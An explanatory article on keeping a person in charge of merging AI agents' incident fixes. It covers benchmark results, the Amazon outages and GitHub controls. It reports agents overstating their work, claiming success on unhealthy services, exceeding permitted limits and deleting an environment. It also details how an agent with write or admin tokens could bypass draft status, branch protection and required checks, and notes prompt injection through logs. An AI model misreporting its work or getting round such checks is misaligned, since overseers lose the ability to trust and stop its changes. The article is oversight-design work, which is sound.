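# Human review of AI-proposed fixes in incident response: draft pull requests, no auto-merge and duplicate-free proposals

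## From a production alert to a proposed fix

Incident response is the work of restoring a running software service after it fails or slows down. An incident can be as small as a checkout page that takes ten seconds to load or as large as an outage that stops a whole company. For most of the history of online services, people did this work by hand, with some help from scripts. AI agents now do a growing part of it. They search the logs, look for a likely cause and write a change that should remove it. Many teams keep the change as a proposal until a person decides whether it should reach production, the system that customers use.

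### The path of a change

An incident usually begins with an alert, an automatic message that some measurement, such as the share of failed requests, has crossed a threshold. The message goes to the engineer on call, whose turn it is to respond, even at night. *Incident Management Guide*, by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues at Google, advises teams to base alerts on what users experience and not on the internal behaviour of the system. Such an alert rarely contains the cause, so the engineer has to find it in the logs (the time-stamped lines that a program writes as it runs), in charts and in the list of recent changes. A runbook, also called a playbook, lists the steps to take for known kinds of failure.

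An agent is an AI model that uses tools to work through a task in steps. It runs a command or searches a log, then uses the result to choose the next step. *Building the Always-On Watcher*, a guide to one such system with working code, compares the agent's steps with those of a human on-call team. The steps are nearly the same until the last one, where a person reviews the fix and merges it.

The fix goes through a code host such as GitHub, which stores the team's code and the history of every change. The main version of the code is on the default branch. A person or agent writing a change works on a separate branch, so the main version isn't affected yet. A diff lists the differences between the two branches, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added one.

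A pull request is a proposal to bring the changes on one branch into another. On its page, colleagues read the diff, comment on single lines and ask for corrections. The author can open it as a draft to mark the work as unfinished. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, nobody can merge a draft, and GitHub does not automatically ask the owners of the affected code to review it. Meanwhile, continuous integration (CI) builds the changed code and runs the team's tests on it. The results appear on the same page. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the merge comes last, after the reviews and the required checks.

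Merging adds a change to the main code, while deploying puts the new version into production. A team can start each deployment by hand or, as GitHub's *Continuous deployment* explains, configure deployment to start whenever new code reaches the default branch. In the second case, whoever merges a change also changes production, usually within minutes.

### The checkout-svc incident

*Build an SRE incident response agent with Claude Managed Agents* (Bhat, 2026), a tutorial Anthropic published in April 2026, follows one incident through most of these stages. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running, and Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's hosted service for running agents. The incident is invented, the log is a sample file, and local stand-ins replace the paging service, code host and monitoring system. But the agent's text comes from an actual run,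 so the tutorial is a fair example of what a reviewer would receive, though it isn't evidence of how often such fixes work.

The alert concerns a service called checkout-svc, which is stuck in a crash loop and has restarted seven times in five minutes. Bhat's program opens a new agent session for every alert, so a second delivery of the same alert would start a second investigation. The agent finds three files in its workspace: a log, a configuration file and a runbook for memory failures. Its instructions are to trace the alert to a root cause and make the smallest safe fix.

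The service runs on Kubernetes, a system that starts programs in isolated containers and restarts them when they die. The team can set a memory request and a memory limit for each container. The request is the amount of memory Kubernetes sets aside when it chooses a machine for the container, and the limit is the most the container is allowed to use. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, the operating system may kill a process in a container that tries to exceed its limit, and Kubernetes then restarts the container if its settings allow. The kill appears in the logs as "OOMKilled" ("OOM" stands for "out of memory") with exit code 137.

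That code is in the checkout-svc log, and the agent soon finds it. On starting, the service loads a cache of 14,092 prices. Its heap, the memory in which a program keeps its working data, climbs to 121MB out of 128MB. A function that recalculates prices then asks for another 8MB, fails to get it, and the container dies. In the configuration file the agent finds a limit of 128Mi (mebibytes, slightly larger than megabytes). It concludes that the limit is too small for the cache, edits the file and opens a pull request. Without the surrounding lines, the diff looks like this:

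```
requests:
-  memory: 128Mi
+  memory: 256Mi
limits:
-  memory: 128Mi
+  memory: 512Mi
```

The accompanying text cites the cache size, the heap readings and a crash "after ~2 minutes" as evidence. The agent justifies the 512Mi figure only by saying that such a limit is standard for services that keep a cache. The "Verification" section repeats the argument and reports no test. The agent's standing instructions require every such pull request to cite the runbook behind it, but this one does not, although Bhat reports that the agent matched the failure to the runbook.

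The diff has a side effect that the agent doesn't mention. Before the change, the memory request and limit were equal. Afterwards, the service may use twice the memory that Kubernetes has set aside for it. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a container that exceeds its request is a likely candidate for eviction when its machine runs short of memory. That may be a good trade for this service, but it is still a decision, and a hurried reader would skip the two lines of the diff that contain it.

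The agent then asks the on-call engineer for approval and waits, since its instructions forbid it to merge before getting it. After Bhat answers "approved", the agent merges the pull request and posts a report under the heading "Incident Resolved".

### Proposing, approving and carrying out

When that report appeared, no service had changed. The stand-in for the code host had changed a list entry from "not merged" to "merged". With a real code host, the merge would have changed a file, but the running containers would have kept their 128Mi limit until a deployment replaced them. The agent's own report describes the restart as still to come.

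Proposing a change, approving it and carrying it out are separate steps that different parties can perform. A wrong proposal wastes some of a reader's time, but neither a proposal nor an approval changes production by itself. Carrying out the change means merging and deploying it, and customers notice nothing until then. In Bhat's tutorial, the agent proposes a change, a person approves it, and the agent merges it. The person approves by answering the agent's question, not through a review on the code host. In Bhat's sketch of a Slack version, the engineer receives the agent's short summary with "Approve" and "Reject" buttons, and can press either without opening the diff.

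OpenAI's *Build an SRE agent for incident response* separates approving a fix from carrying it out more sharply. In its example, the agent can propose a rollback to an earlier version that worked. The proposal stays pending until a responder clicks a button in Slack. The program then gives the agent a result with two fields, the decision and a note that nothing has been executed. The example contains no code that performs the rollback, so the faulty version would keep running after an engineer clicked "approve".

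At least one team at Anthropic gives more of the work to people. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer on the team that runs the company's CI describes an agent that posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Its fixes most often arrive as a pull request, which the engineer on call reviews, merges and deploys. The system in *Building the Always-On Watcher* divides the work the same way up to the merge. Its agent stops at a draft pull request, which a person has to mark ready before merging.

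### A low limit or a leak

The checkout-svc change is hard to approve because two different faults would produce the same diff. The service may need a steady 200MB or so and have a limit that was set too low, in which case raising the limit to 512Mi fixes the problem. Or it may have a memory leak, meaning it holds on to memory it no longer needs and its use climbs for as long as it runs. A higher limit would then only delay the crash.

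The full log, which Anthropic published alongside the tutorial, covers four runs of one copy of the service, just under six minutes in all.

| Run | Cache loaded after | Heap readings | Killed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 s | 101, then 118 MiB | 1 min 59 s |
| 2 | 30 s | 104, then 121 MiB | 1 min 23 s |
| 3 | 27 s | 119 MiB | 1 min 11 s |
| 4 | not logged | none | 39 s |

The agent's "every ~2 minutes" is true only of the first run. While investigating, it also treated readings of 101, 118 and 121MB as a single two-minute climb, although the 121MB reading came from the second run. These small errors do not refute the diagnosis, but a reviewer who relied on the agent's account would see a more regular pattern than the log supports.

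More importantly, the heap keeps growing after the cache has finished loading. In the first run it gains 17MiB in 37 seconds, while the log shows no sign that the cache has grown. This could be a leak, but a healthy program can show the same pattern, since many programs let discarded data accumulate for a while before clearing it, and recalculating thousands of prices may take a lot of working memory. If the heap kept growing at the pace of the first two runs, the service would reach 512MiB about twelve to sixteen minutes after starting. This is a crude extrapolation from two readings per run, but it suggests the fix might help only briefly.

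Neither explanation accounts for the last column, where each run is shorter than the one before. Each restart begins with an empty heap, so a fixed need or a steady leak should kill the service after roughly the same time in every run. One possible reason is heavier traffic, with customers retrying their failed orders. The agent also does not follow up on another clue in the log. The running software's version number contains the date April 6, and the crashes came shortly after 3 a.m. on April 7. If the previous version had run for weeks within 128Mi, the new code would be suspect, and a rollback might be a better fix than a higher limit. The agent's three files don't show how the previous version behaved.

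A longer record of memory use would settle the matter. The software vendor CloudBolt notes that an out-of-memory kill can result from a badly chosen limit, steadily growing use or a fault in a recent release, and that telling them apart takes historical data. In Google Cloud's *Put it all together*, a worked example with the same symptom, a chart of memory over time showed the pattern of a leak, and the logs then pointed to an application that loaded large image files whole. The checkout-svc agent had no such chart, and its log could not have supplied one, because every run was killed at the limit before anyone could see whether memory use would level off.

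Agents have mistaken the symptom for the cause in real systems too. In *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, Pinto (2026) followed a coding agent through eight incidents at a company that sends marketing messages. In the first, containers kept running out of memory, and the quick fix doubled their limit from 2Gi to 4Gi. The containers stopped being killed, but Pinto records that this fixed only the symptom. The cause was a step that loaded an entire audience of customers into memory at once, and it was still there. With the memory pressure gone, a second fault became visible in the database. The program's memory use grew with the data, and the company's customer base was growing quickly, so the original problem was neither a leak nor a limit set too low.

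Some evidence suggests that agents tend to give this kind of answer. When the monitoring company Coroot deliberately triggered a memory leak in a demonstration service, the model behind its diagnostic tool found the right service but suggested raising the memory limit, which Coroot's *Recommendation Service Memory Leak* marks as incomplete. That was a 2025 model, and newer ones may well do better. But in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a conference talk published in August 2026, Palcuie, who works on reliability at Anthropic, describes a similar habit in Claude. In one recurring type of incident, the servers lose a cache and have to redo a lot of work, so requests and errors rise sharply together. When shown the graph, Claude takes this for a shortage of capacity and recommends more servers, and Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times.

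Approving the checkout-svc change can still be reasonable. Customers cannot pay while the service is down, and a higher limit could get it running again at once, leaving the search for a leak until morning. An engineer might approve the change for that reason while doubting the stated root cause. That is different from accepting the new limit as the remedy, which is how the pull request presents it. The four changed lines are the same whether the limit is too low or the service leaks memory, so the engineer still has to ask which is true. If there is a leak, the higher limit will only delay the crash.

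## Why the merge is left to a person

While the engineer on call decides about the checkout-svc change, customers cannot pay. A team that insists on this review is accepting a longer outage in some cases, and it needs a good reason. The usual reason is an argument with five premises:

1. Agents' fixes are often wrong.
2. A wrong change to production can do more harm than the incident itself.
3. The merge is the last place where stopping a wrong change is cheap.
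4. A person at the merge stops enough wrong changes to matter.
5. Waiting for that person costs less than the stopped changes would have cost.

Many developers also believe that a named person must be accountable for whatever runs in production. That would be a reason to have a person do the merge even if data showed that auto-merge worked better.

### How often agents' fixes fail

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark of how well agents repair running systems. It uses three working applications on Kubernetes: a chat system modelled on Slack, an online shop and a business-management package. The researchers injected one or more faults in each of 20 tasks and ran simulated traffic against the applications. In several tasks, a database accepts too few connections for the load. The agent gets logs, measurements and narrow permissions, and has an hour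 to repair the system.

Fu and colleagues use a stricter test than some earlier benchmarks, which counted an incident as solved once the alert cleared. After the agent stops, their scripts monitor the service for three minutes under fresh traffic. The scripts also restart the service or trigger the fault again to test whether the repair holds, and check that the agent left protected data alone and changed only what the task allowed. An attempt must satisfy every check to pass.

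The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting, passed 64.3% of the time. Across all ten models, fewer than four in ten of the 3,000 attempts passed. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose only from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of an attempt more than doubled.

Agents usually started in the right place, taking their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, but many problems came later. In 1,638 attempts, the agent took every step of the reference solution, yet 41% of these attempts still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped too early, while a backlog was still draining or damaged records were still in place. In nearly all the others, it failed a safety check, sometimes by spoiling its own work. For example, some agents set a connection pool's size correctly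 and then raised it above the permitted limit.

Partial repairs should worry a reviewer most. On tasks with several faults, agents carried out only part of the solution 595 times and declared the job complete in 549 of those cases. Only 15 of the 595 passed. In most of these cases, a reviewer would have been told that the repair was complete when a fault remained.

A correct diagnosis does not guarantee a correct fix. AWS says that early users of its incident agent reported root-cause accuracy of up to 94%. But Fu and colleagues cite the R2Act benchmark, in which between 39.5% and 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action.

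A team can't infer its own failure rate from these figures, because the tasks target known weak spots of the leading models and everyday incidents are probably easier. The agents also changed live systems directly, whereas a fix made through a pull request is usually saved in the team's files and survives a restart. That would remove some of the 782 failures in which the repair did not last. Forbidden changes, which occurred in 448 failures, would at least be visible in the diff. But the diff doesn't show whether the service has recovered, and in 756 failures the agent declared success while the service was still unhealthy. These kinds of failure overlap. "Often wrong" is therefore a fair description of even the best agents on hard incidents, but there is less evidence about routine ones.

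### What a wrong change can cost

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours. Customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts, and more than 22,000 users reported problems to an outage tracker, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Amazon blamed a software deployment, so one faulty change can lose a company hours of sales. How much AI contributed to Amazon's troubles is disputed.

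The Financial Times had seen an internal Amazon briefing that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*, the newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon had always reviewed code, as The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* noted, so only a separate rule for AI output would have been new. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relayed press reports that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting the briefing was written for, and that the senior vice president in charge had promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

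Amazon disputes this account, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it introduced no new approval requirement. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Outsiders cannot check which account of the approval rule is right, so it would be a mistake to cite the rule as established practice at Amazon.

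An earlier case is closer to an agent acting alone. The Financial Times reported that AWS had a 13-hour outage in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* relays the newspaper's account that Kiro chose to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon blames a misconfigured access role, an error it says could have occurred with any tool or by hand. It also says the event affected a single cost-reporting service in one of 39 regions and that no customer enquired about it. Even so, Amazon then added safeguards that included mandatory peer review for production access, so a second person now checks a change before it reaches production.

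No account describes any of these changes as a fix for an incident, so they support the premise only indirectly. They suggest that the harm from a wrong change depends heavily on what it touches. If 512Mi is the wrong memory limit, checkout-svc keeps crashing and customers are about as well off as before. But deleting an environment can turn a small fault into a day-long outage.

The wiki case also counts against the argument for human review, because a person was between the AI tool and production and acted on the tool's bad advice.

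### Stopping a change before or after the merge

A faulty fix caught before the merge wastes only a reviewer's time, but once it reaches production, somebody has to push out another change to remove it. The obvious way is a rollback, but rollbacks get harder as agents write more code, because more changes land after the faulty one. *AI in SRE*, a paper on Google's practice by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, calls this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem". If dozens of other changes have gone in since the last good version, a rollback removes those too, possibly including security patches.

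Some teams can still stop a fault easily after the merge, using feature flags or canary releases. A feature flag is a switch that turns a piece of code on or off without a new deployment. A canary release sends a small share of traffic to the new version before everyone gets it. Anthropic's CI team uses both, so a faulty change can be in its main code and still reach few users. The decision to merge matters less for such teams, and it matters most where merging sends a change to all customers at once.

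Papapanagiotou and colleagues doubt that people can keep reading code at all. They expect the volume of changes to grow four- to tenfold, and argue that reviewing that much code line by line tires reviewers, who then approve changes without reading them. They want people to review designs, intentions and policies instead, and a separate agent to check the code. Their forecast is plausible for ordinary development, but it applies less to incident fixes, which should arrive only about as often as incidents do if each incident produces one proposal.

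### When a review pays for itself

A short calculation shows how the premises fit together. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's fix is faulty. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of faulty changes that a reviewer stops, and *L* the extra loss when a faulty fix reaches production. On average a review saves *p* × *d* × *L*, so it pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > cost of waiting.

Suppose that *p* is 0.3, *d* is 0.6 and *L* is $50,000. These values are illustrative, though *p* is close to the failure rate of the best configuration in Incident-Arena. The review then saves 0.3 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $9,000. If the outage costs $1,000 a minute and the review takes 15 minutes, waiting costs $15,000, so in this example the team should merge at once.

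Even a reviewer who caught every faulty fix would save $15,000, only enough to cover the cost of the review. Faster review would help more, because the review saves more than it costs once it takes less than nine minutes.

The $15,000 figure may slightly overstate the cost of waiting for a reviewer. If a faulty fix would not have ended the outage anyway, waiting prolongs the outage only when the fix is good, which is 70% of the time. That lowers the expected cost of waiting to $10,500, still more than $9,000. But a team that merges a useless fix at once finds out sooner that it has to look elsewhere, so the actual cost may be closer to $15,000.

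Two other situations give very different answers:

| Situation | A review saves | A 15-minute wait costs |
|---|---|---|
| The outage continues | $9,000 | $15,000 |
| The outage continues, and a faulty fix could destroy data (*L* = $1 million) | $180,000 | $15,000 |
| A rollback has already ended the outage | $9,000 | Little more than the reviewer's time |

With a million dollars at stake, the team could wait three hours for a review before the delay cost more than the review saved. This is a reason to treat a database change differently from a memory limit change, even when the same agent wrote both.

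The last row is the most useful. The detection rate is the number a team is least likely to know, but it hardly matters once the outage is over. If 15 minutes of an engineer's time cost $30, a reviewer who caught only one in a hundred faulty changes would still save $150. During the outage, a poor detection rate is a strong reason not to make customers wait for review. The case for review therefore depends most on people catching enough faults when time is short, which is also when they are most likely to skim.

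### Stopping the outage first

Experienced teams try to get into that last row as quickly as they can. They first mitigate, meaning they do whatever stops the harm to users, and look for a lasting fix afterwards. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) explains that Google's engineers measure the time until the harm to users stops, not the time until someone has repaired the fault. They choose from a short list of standard steps, such as restarting the program, rolling back, adding capacity or sending traffic elsewhere, often before they know the cause.

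A step of this kind needs less scrutiny than new code because the team has used it many times and can usually reverse it, so both *p* and *L* are lower. But Carlesso and Medrano Llamas point out that a rollback is generally safe but may not be while the service is receiving a new configuration. For that reason, Google's command-line tool still prompts the engineer to confirm each step.

In one simple case from Anthropic's CI team, a colleague reported one evening that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. The agent traced the problem to a feature flag switched on that morning and judged it safe to switch off. The colleague switched it off at the on-call engineer's request, and three minutes later the agent confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. Nobody had to merge anything to get the tests running again, and any lasting fix could wait for a proper review.

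The objection that human review prolongs outages mostly does not apply once a rollback or a flag has ended the outage. The reviewer can then take longer and may catch more. If the workaround loses the company $10 a minute, a fix that waits eight hours until the morning costs $4,800, which is still less than the $9,000 that the review saves.

Mitigation does not always work, however. In Google's own example, Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe a simulated outage in which the agent suggests a restart, the engineer approves it, and the service stays down. The agent then finds an error in a recent configuration change and writes a patch to reverse the change. The engineer has to review, approve and submit the patch, then wait for the rollout, while users are still affected. The objection has force here because time spent on review prolongs the outage.

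A team can shorten the review. The engineer on call is already awake and has followed the investigation, so reading a small diff need not take 15 minutes. AWS limits its agent to three changed files to keep changes targeted and predictable. It also helps if the agent lists the options it rejected. In *AI in SRE*, the post that introduces Google's paper, Malesevic and Heiser require agents to explain which other options they considered. The checkout-svc pull request listed no alternatives, although a rollback was an obvious one.

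An agent also saves time before anyone reaches the merge. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that, in a controlled comparison at Google, giving engineers an AI-written hypothesis about the cause cut the average time to mitigation by 10%. People still approved and carried out every action, so a team that leaves the merge to a person can still save some of the time. Some services let an agent act alone when even a quick review is too slow and the possible harm is small.

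A fast decision makes sense for checkout-svc, because the outage blocks every sale and a wrong memory limit would do little further harm.

### Who answers for the change

Unlike the earlier arguments, the argument from accountability does not depend on how many faults the reviewer catches. Someone has to decide that a change is acceptable, explain it if it goes wrong and make sure the team learns from it.

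Developers put a lot of weight on this. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from a July 2025 survey that asked 860 Microsoft developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work and what they did not want it to handle. Three AI models sorted the answers into themes, which two researchers checked.

Choudhuri and colleagues report that about a fifth of the 353 developers who wrote substantive answers about development work wanted a tool for live incidents. It would gather the logs, find the change that probably caused the failure, weigh competing explanations and propose a narrow patch with a test. This is close to what on-call agents now do. The researchers also report that developers unanimously required explicit human review before any code change goes in.

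The 101 who wrote about operations wanted human control even earlier in the process. They did not want AI to change production without oversight, and they ruled out autonomous rollbacks, even though a rollback can limit the harm while a fix waits for review. One of them would give AI no permissions "to do anything but read and alert". A rollback can go wrong too, but if an outage costs $1,000 a minute, keeping every such decision with a person is expensive, particularly at night.

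Choudhuri and colleagues found that the boundary followed accountability, ownership and professional identity. Developers drew it even around tasks they thought AI could plausibly handle, so the researchers expect it to remain as models improve. That prediction is uncertain because the answers come from one company and from a time when agents were much weaker. People who have watched an agent make many good rollbacks may feel differently about the next one.

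Accountability also requires the named approver to read the change. An engineer who approves changes unread can be questioned afterwards but does not stop bad ones from being merged. Some of the surveyed developers feared that such rubber-stamp approval could erode oversight.

Companies have built human responsibility for code into their rules. At Anthropic, every pull request has a named human owner, regardless of who or what wrote the code. Amazon revised its guideline for software engineers in October 2026. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) writes that the outcome matters most, not the choice of tools. An engineer judged by outcomes can hardly blame the agent for a bad merge.

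### Where Anthropic, AWS and Google draw the line

All three companies leave the merge to a person in the workflows they describe, but they differ in what else they let an agent do.

| Workflow | The agent does alone | A person does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CI on-call | Investigates and writes the fix; a separate agent turns feature flags up or down | Reviews, merges and deploys the fix |
| AWS, sample workflow | Investigates, writes the fix and opens the pull request | Reviews, approves and merges; deployment follows automatically |
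| Google, command-line tool (January 2026) | Investigates, proposes mitigations and writes the patch | Confirms each production change; approves and submits the patch |
| Google, AI Operator | Investigates; carries out mitigations for minor incidents | Approves mitigations for critical operations |

AWS automates the most steps before the merge. An alarm starts an investigation, and the resulting plan goes to a second agent, which edits the code on a separate branch. Under its instructions, that agent may not add files, delete anything or introduce new dependencies, and it must change nothing if the plan is ambiguous. Scripts then count the changed files, look for edits to protected ones and check the syntax before the pull request opens. None of the checks AWS lists tests whether the fix would end the incident, so the reviewer has to judge that. The merge is also the last point at which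 a person can stop the change, because deployment follows automatically. Anthropic's engineers deploy in a separate step after merging, which gives them one more chance to stop a change.

A ban on merging can still leave an agent free to change production. The flag agent at Anthropic watches the first traffic to reach a new feature and raises or lowers the feature's share of users by itself. This fits the calculation above, because a flag is quick to reverse and the feature reaches few users at first. A mistake therefore does little harm, and waiting for approval would prevent even less.

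In Google's AI Operator, the same reasoning applies to each action separately. The agent never acts on production directly but sends its plan to a control program, which does a trial run, checks that the action belongs to an open incident and looks for other changes in progress. If the risk looks too high given the current state of the system, the program withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and asks an engineer. Engineers can also pause all agent actions at once.

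Anthropic and Google also disagree about agent identity, which matters for accountability. The engineer who built Anthropic's flag agent gave it his own permissions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues reject that arrangement and want every agent to have its own identity, with access granted only when needed, so that a record of its actions can never be mistaken for a person's. Anthropic's arrangement makes it clear who is responsible for the agent, but it may be harder to tell afterwards whether the engineer or the agent made a given change.

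Carlesso and Medrano Llamas write that human confirmation of mitigations at Google is important "at the moment" but that this will change as confidence in the agents grows. They are referring to restarts and rollbacks, though, and in their example a person still approves the code.

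## What draft status and a ban on auto-merge enforce

To leave merging to a person rather than the agent, a team using GitHub can open the agent's changes as draft pull requests, forbid auto-merge and set up branch protection, which blocks a merge until the required approvals and checks are present. These controls can't make a reviewer read the diff, and anyone with the right permission, which sometimes includes the agent, can lift or bypass each of them.

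### Draft status

Nobody can merge a draft until someone marks it ready for review, which takes one click or one command. According to GitHub's *Changing the stage of a pull request*, the pull request's author and anyone with write permission to the repository can do this. An agent that opens a pull request under its own account is the author, so it can mark its own draft ready unless another control prevents this. If it also has write permission, it may then be able to merge the pull request.

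On its own, draft status mostly prevents accidents, such as a colleague merging half-finished work. It does little to stop the agent that wrote the change from merging it. It does even less if the agent runs under an engineer's account, because GitHub then treats the agent's actions as the engineer's and allows whatever the engineer's credentials permit.

Drafts can also slow the response to an incident. GitHub doesn't ask code owners (the people responsible for particular files) to review a draft, so a draft opened overnight may go unnoticed unless the agent also posts a link where the on-call engineer will see it. But a reviewer who finds a problem can turn an open pull request back into a draft, so nobody can merge it until someone marks it ready again.

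### Auto-merge and other ways for software to merge

GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* defines auto-merge as a feature that merges a pull request once all required reviews and checks have passed. The team must first enable it for the repository, and then anyone with write permission can turn it on for an individual pull request.

Auto-merge doesn't remove any requirement, so its risk depends on what the team requires. If the team requires an approval, someone still has to approve the change, but it merges when the tests finish, perhaps after the approver has gone offline. If the team requires only passing tests, a change can reach the main branch without anyone having seen it.

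With auto-merge disabled, an agent that has a shell and a suitable access token can still wait for the last check to pass and then run *gh pr merge* in GitHub's command-line tool, which has the same result. The command also has an option to use administrator privileges to merge a pull request that does not meet the requirements. To enforce a ban on auto-merge, the team therefore needs to both disable the feature and give the agent credentials that cannot merge.

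Even then, the ban only requires a person to act. GitHub records the same click whether the engineer studied the diff for 15 minutes or never opened it. The team gets a chance to stop the change and a record of who made the decision.

### Required approvals

An administrator can use branch protection to require a set number of approvals before a merge, either from people with write permission or from the code owners of the affected files. Collaborators can then change the protected branch only through an approved pull request.

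GitHub's *About protected branches* describes several defaults that matter more once agents have write permission. The protection rules do not apply to administrators unless the team extends them, so an agent with an administrator's token can bypass them. If a reviewer has requested changes and is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss that review unless the team restricts who may do so. Anyone with write permission, including an integration, can also set the result of a required check, so an agent could mark its own tests as passed. A team can prevent this by naming the one app whose result counts.

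Requiring one approval does not always bring in a second person. GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests, so a change written by a person needs somebody else's approval. When an agent is the author, the engineer who asked for the fix can approve it without anyone else looking at it. That engineer also framed the problem, and someone who told the agent to raise a memory limit may not be the best person to notice that a rollback would have been safer.

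Anthropic's Claude Tag, an agent that teams call from Slack, opens pull requests under its own GitHub identity, so they appear in the team's review queue like any others. This makes it obvious that software wrote the change, but the rule against approving one's own work then applies to the app, not to the engineer who made the request in Slack. To guarantee that a second person approves the change, the code host has to treat whoever requested it as the author.

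In September, GitHub announced that its AI reviewer can submit approvals that count towards the number required (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. Where it is on and only one approval is required, a change can meet that requirement without approval from a person.

### The rules for GitHub's Copilot cloud agent

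GitHub's Copilot cloud agent combines several of these controls. This coding agent works on a task in the background and delivers a draft pull request. Only users with write access can start it. It can push to only one branch, either a new one or the branch of an existing pull request where someone has mentioned it. Even though it is the author, it cannot mark its pull request ready for review, and it cannot approve or merge it.

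GitHub also doesn't run automatic CI jobs on the agent's code until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that these jobs can have special privileges and access to secrets such as passwords. Running them on unread code could expose those secrets, particularly if the agent has edited the files that define the jobs.

During an incident, this adds a step. The engineer has to open a pull request with no CI results, look through it for anything dangerous and click a button before the tests start. If the tests take ten minutes, the engineer then waits ten more minutes. A team can let the jobs run automatically to avoid this delay, but then they run before anyone has checked the change. By default, the agent also scans its code for security flaws and exposed secrets, checks new dependencies for known problems and has Copilot's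 reviewer review the change. These checks may catch a vulnerability, but they don't test whether the change would end the incident.

If a repository requires approvals, GitHub also doesn't count the approval of the person who requested the change, so another reviewer has to approve it. If the repository requires none, this rule has no effect, and a requester with write permission can mark the draft ready and merge it alone.

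The closest match to incident response is a GitHub automation, which starts the agent on a schedule or in response to an event, without anyone setting the individual task. GitHub attributes the resulting pull requests to the person who created the automation, and that person can't approve them. If that person is on call at night and the rules require one approval, they have to wake a colleague to get it.

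When a different engineer is on call, they can mark the draft ready, approve it and merge it without help. Two people are then nominally responsible for the change, but the automation's creator may not know it exists. A team can avoid the night-time call by having someone outside the on-call rota create the automation. If the team wants two people to read every fix, it has to require two approvals.

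### A separate job opens the pull request

GitHub Agentic Workflows let teams build their own agents on GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for running automated jobs. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a system designed on the assumption that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. One reason is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. An incident agent is exposed to this because logs often contain text from outside, such as search terms or the contents of failed requests.

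The agent therefore gets no secrets and can only read from GitHub. To propose a change, it leaves a request in a buffer. After the agent has stopped, ordinary code with fixed rules filters the request, and a separate job with its own write permission carries it out. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* lists the steps:

1. The system exports the agent's changes as a patch, a file that contains only the differences.
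2. The job fetches the latest version of the code.
3. It applies the patch to a new branch.
4. It pushes the branch and opens the pull request.

If the patch conflicts with newer changes to the main code, the job applies the patch to the version the agent started from. The conflict then shows up on the pull request, where a person has to resolve it.

The pull request opens as a draft by default, and the agent cannot override the workflow's setting. A workflow's author can let whoever starts a run choose whether the pull request opens as a draft, and anyone with write permission can mark the finished draft ready for review. The agent cannot mark it ready because it has no write access of its own.

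By default, the job also rejects any patch that touches protected files. These include lists of a project's outside libraries, the files that control CI and required reviewers, instruction files for agents, and anything in a top-level directory whose name starts with a dot. Changing such a file could bring in malicious code or alter how the next agent behaves. A team can configure the job to allow these edits or to open an issue instead, with instructions for a person to apply or reject the change. If the setting contains an unrecognised value, the job rejects the patch.

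By default, a patch may touch up to 100 files and, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, take up 4,096 kilobytes. That is about 100,000 lines of 40 characters each, far more than anyone could review during an outage, so the limits stop a runaway agent but don't keep a diff readable. AWS's limit of three changed files is much closer to what an incident fix needs.

The checkout-svc change would pass all these filters because it alters only two lines, the memory request and limit, in a Kubernetes configuration file that is not on the protected list. The job might reject a fix for a faulty library version, even a correct one, because the fix would usually have to edit a list of libraries, which is protected. These defaults protect the project's supply chain, so a team that wants to limit incident fixes has to add its own rules, such as a list of allowed files. The job then rejects any patch that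 touches other files.

GitHub also lists an experimental Agentic Workflows output that merges a pull request after certain policy checks pass, and another that approves a waiting CI run. A team that wants a person to take those steps must leave out both outputs. GitHub warns that successfully requesting a review does not prove that the repository enforces human approval. The team still needs branch protection to enforce it.

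### Rules in the prompt and rules in the permissions

In Anthropic's checkout-svc tutorial, only the prompt stopped the agent from merging before the engineer approved. In Bhat's sample code, the function behind the agent's merge tool marks the pull request as merged without checking for approval, so the merge would have gone through if the agent had called it too early.

An agent can misread an instruction, lose track of it in a long session or follow a conflicting one hidden in a log. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had overstepped their written instructions. A rule enforced through permissions holds even when the agent doesn't follow its instructions. For example, the Copilot cloud agent cannot merge a pull request, even if an attacker persuades it to try.

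With a few more lines, the merge function in Bhat's example could look up the engineer's decision and stop if there is none. But for production, Bhat suggests replacing the tutorial's pull request tools with GitHub's MCP server, a ready-made connection between agents and GitHub. This removes the team's own merge function, where the check would go. The agent is still prompted to ask for approval, but the team has to make sure that the agent's token permissions or branch protection block a merge without it.

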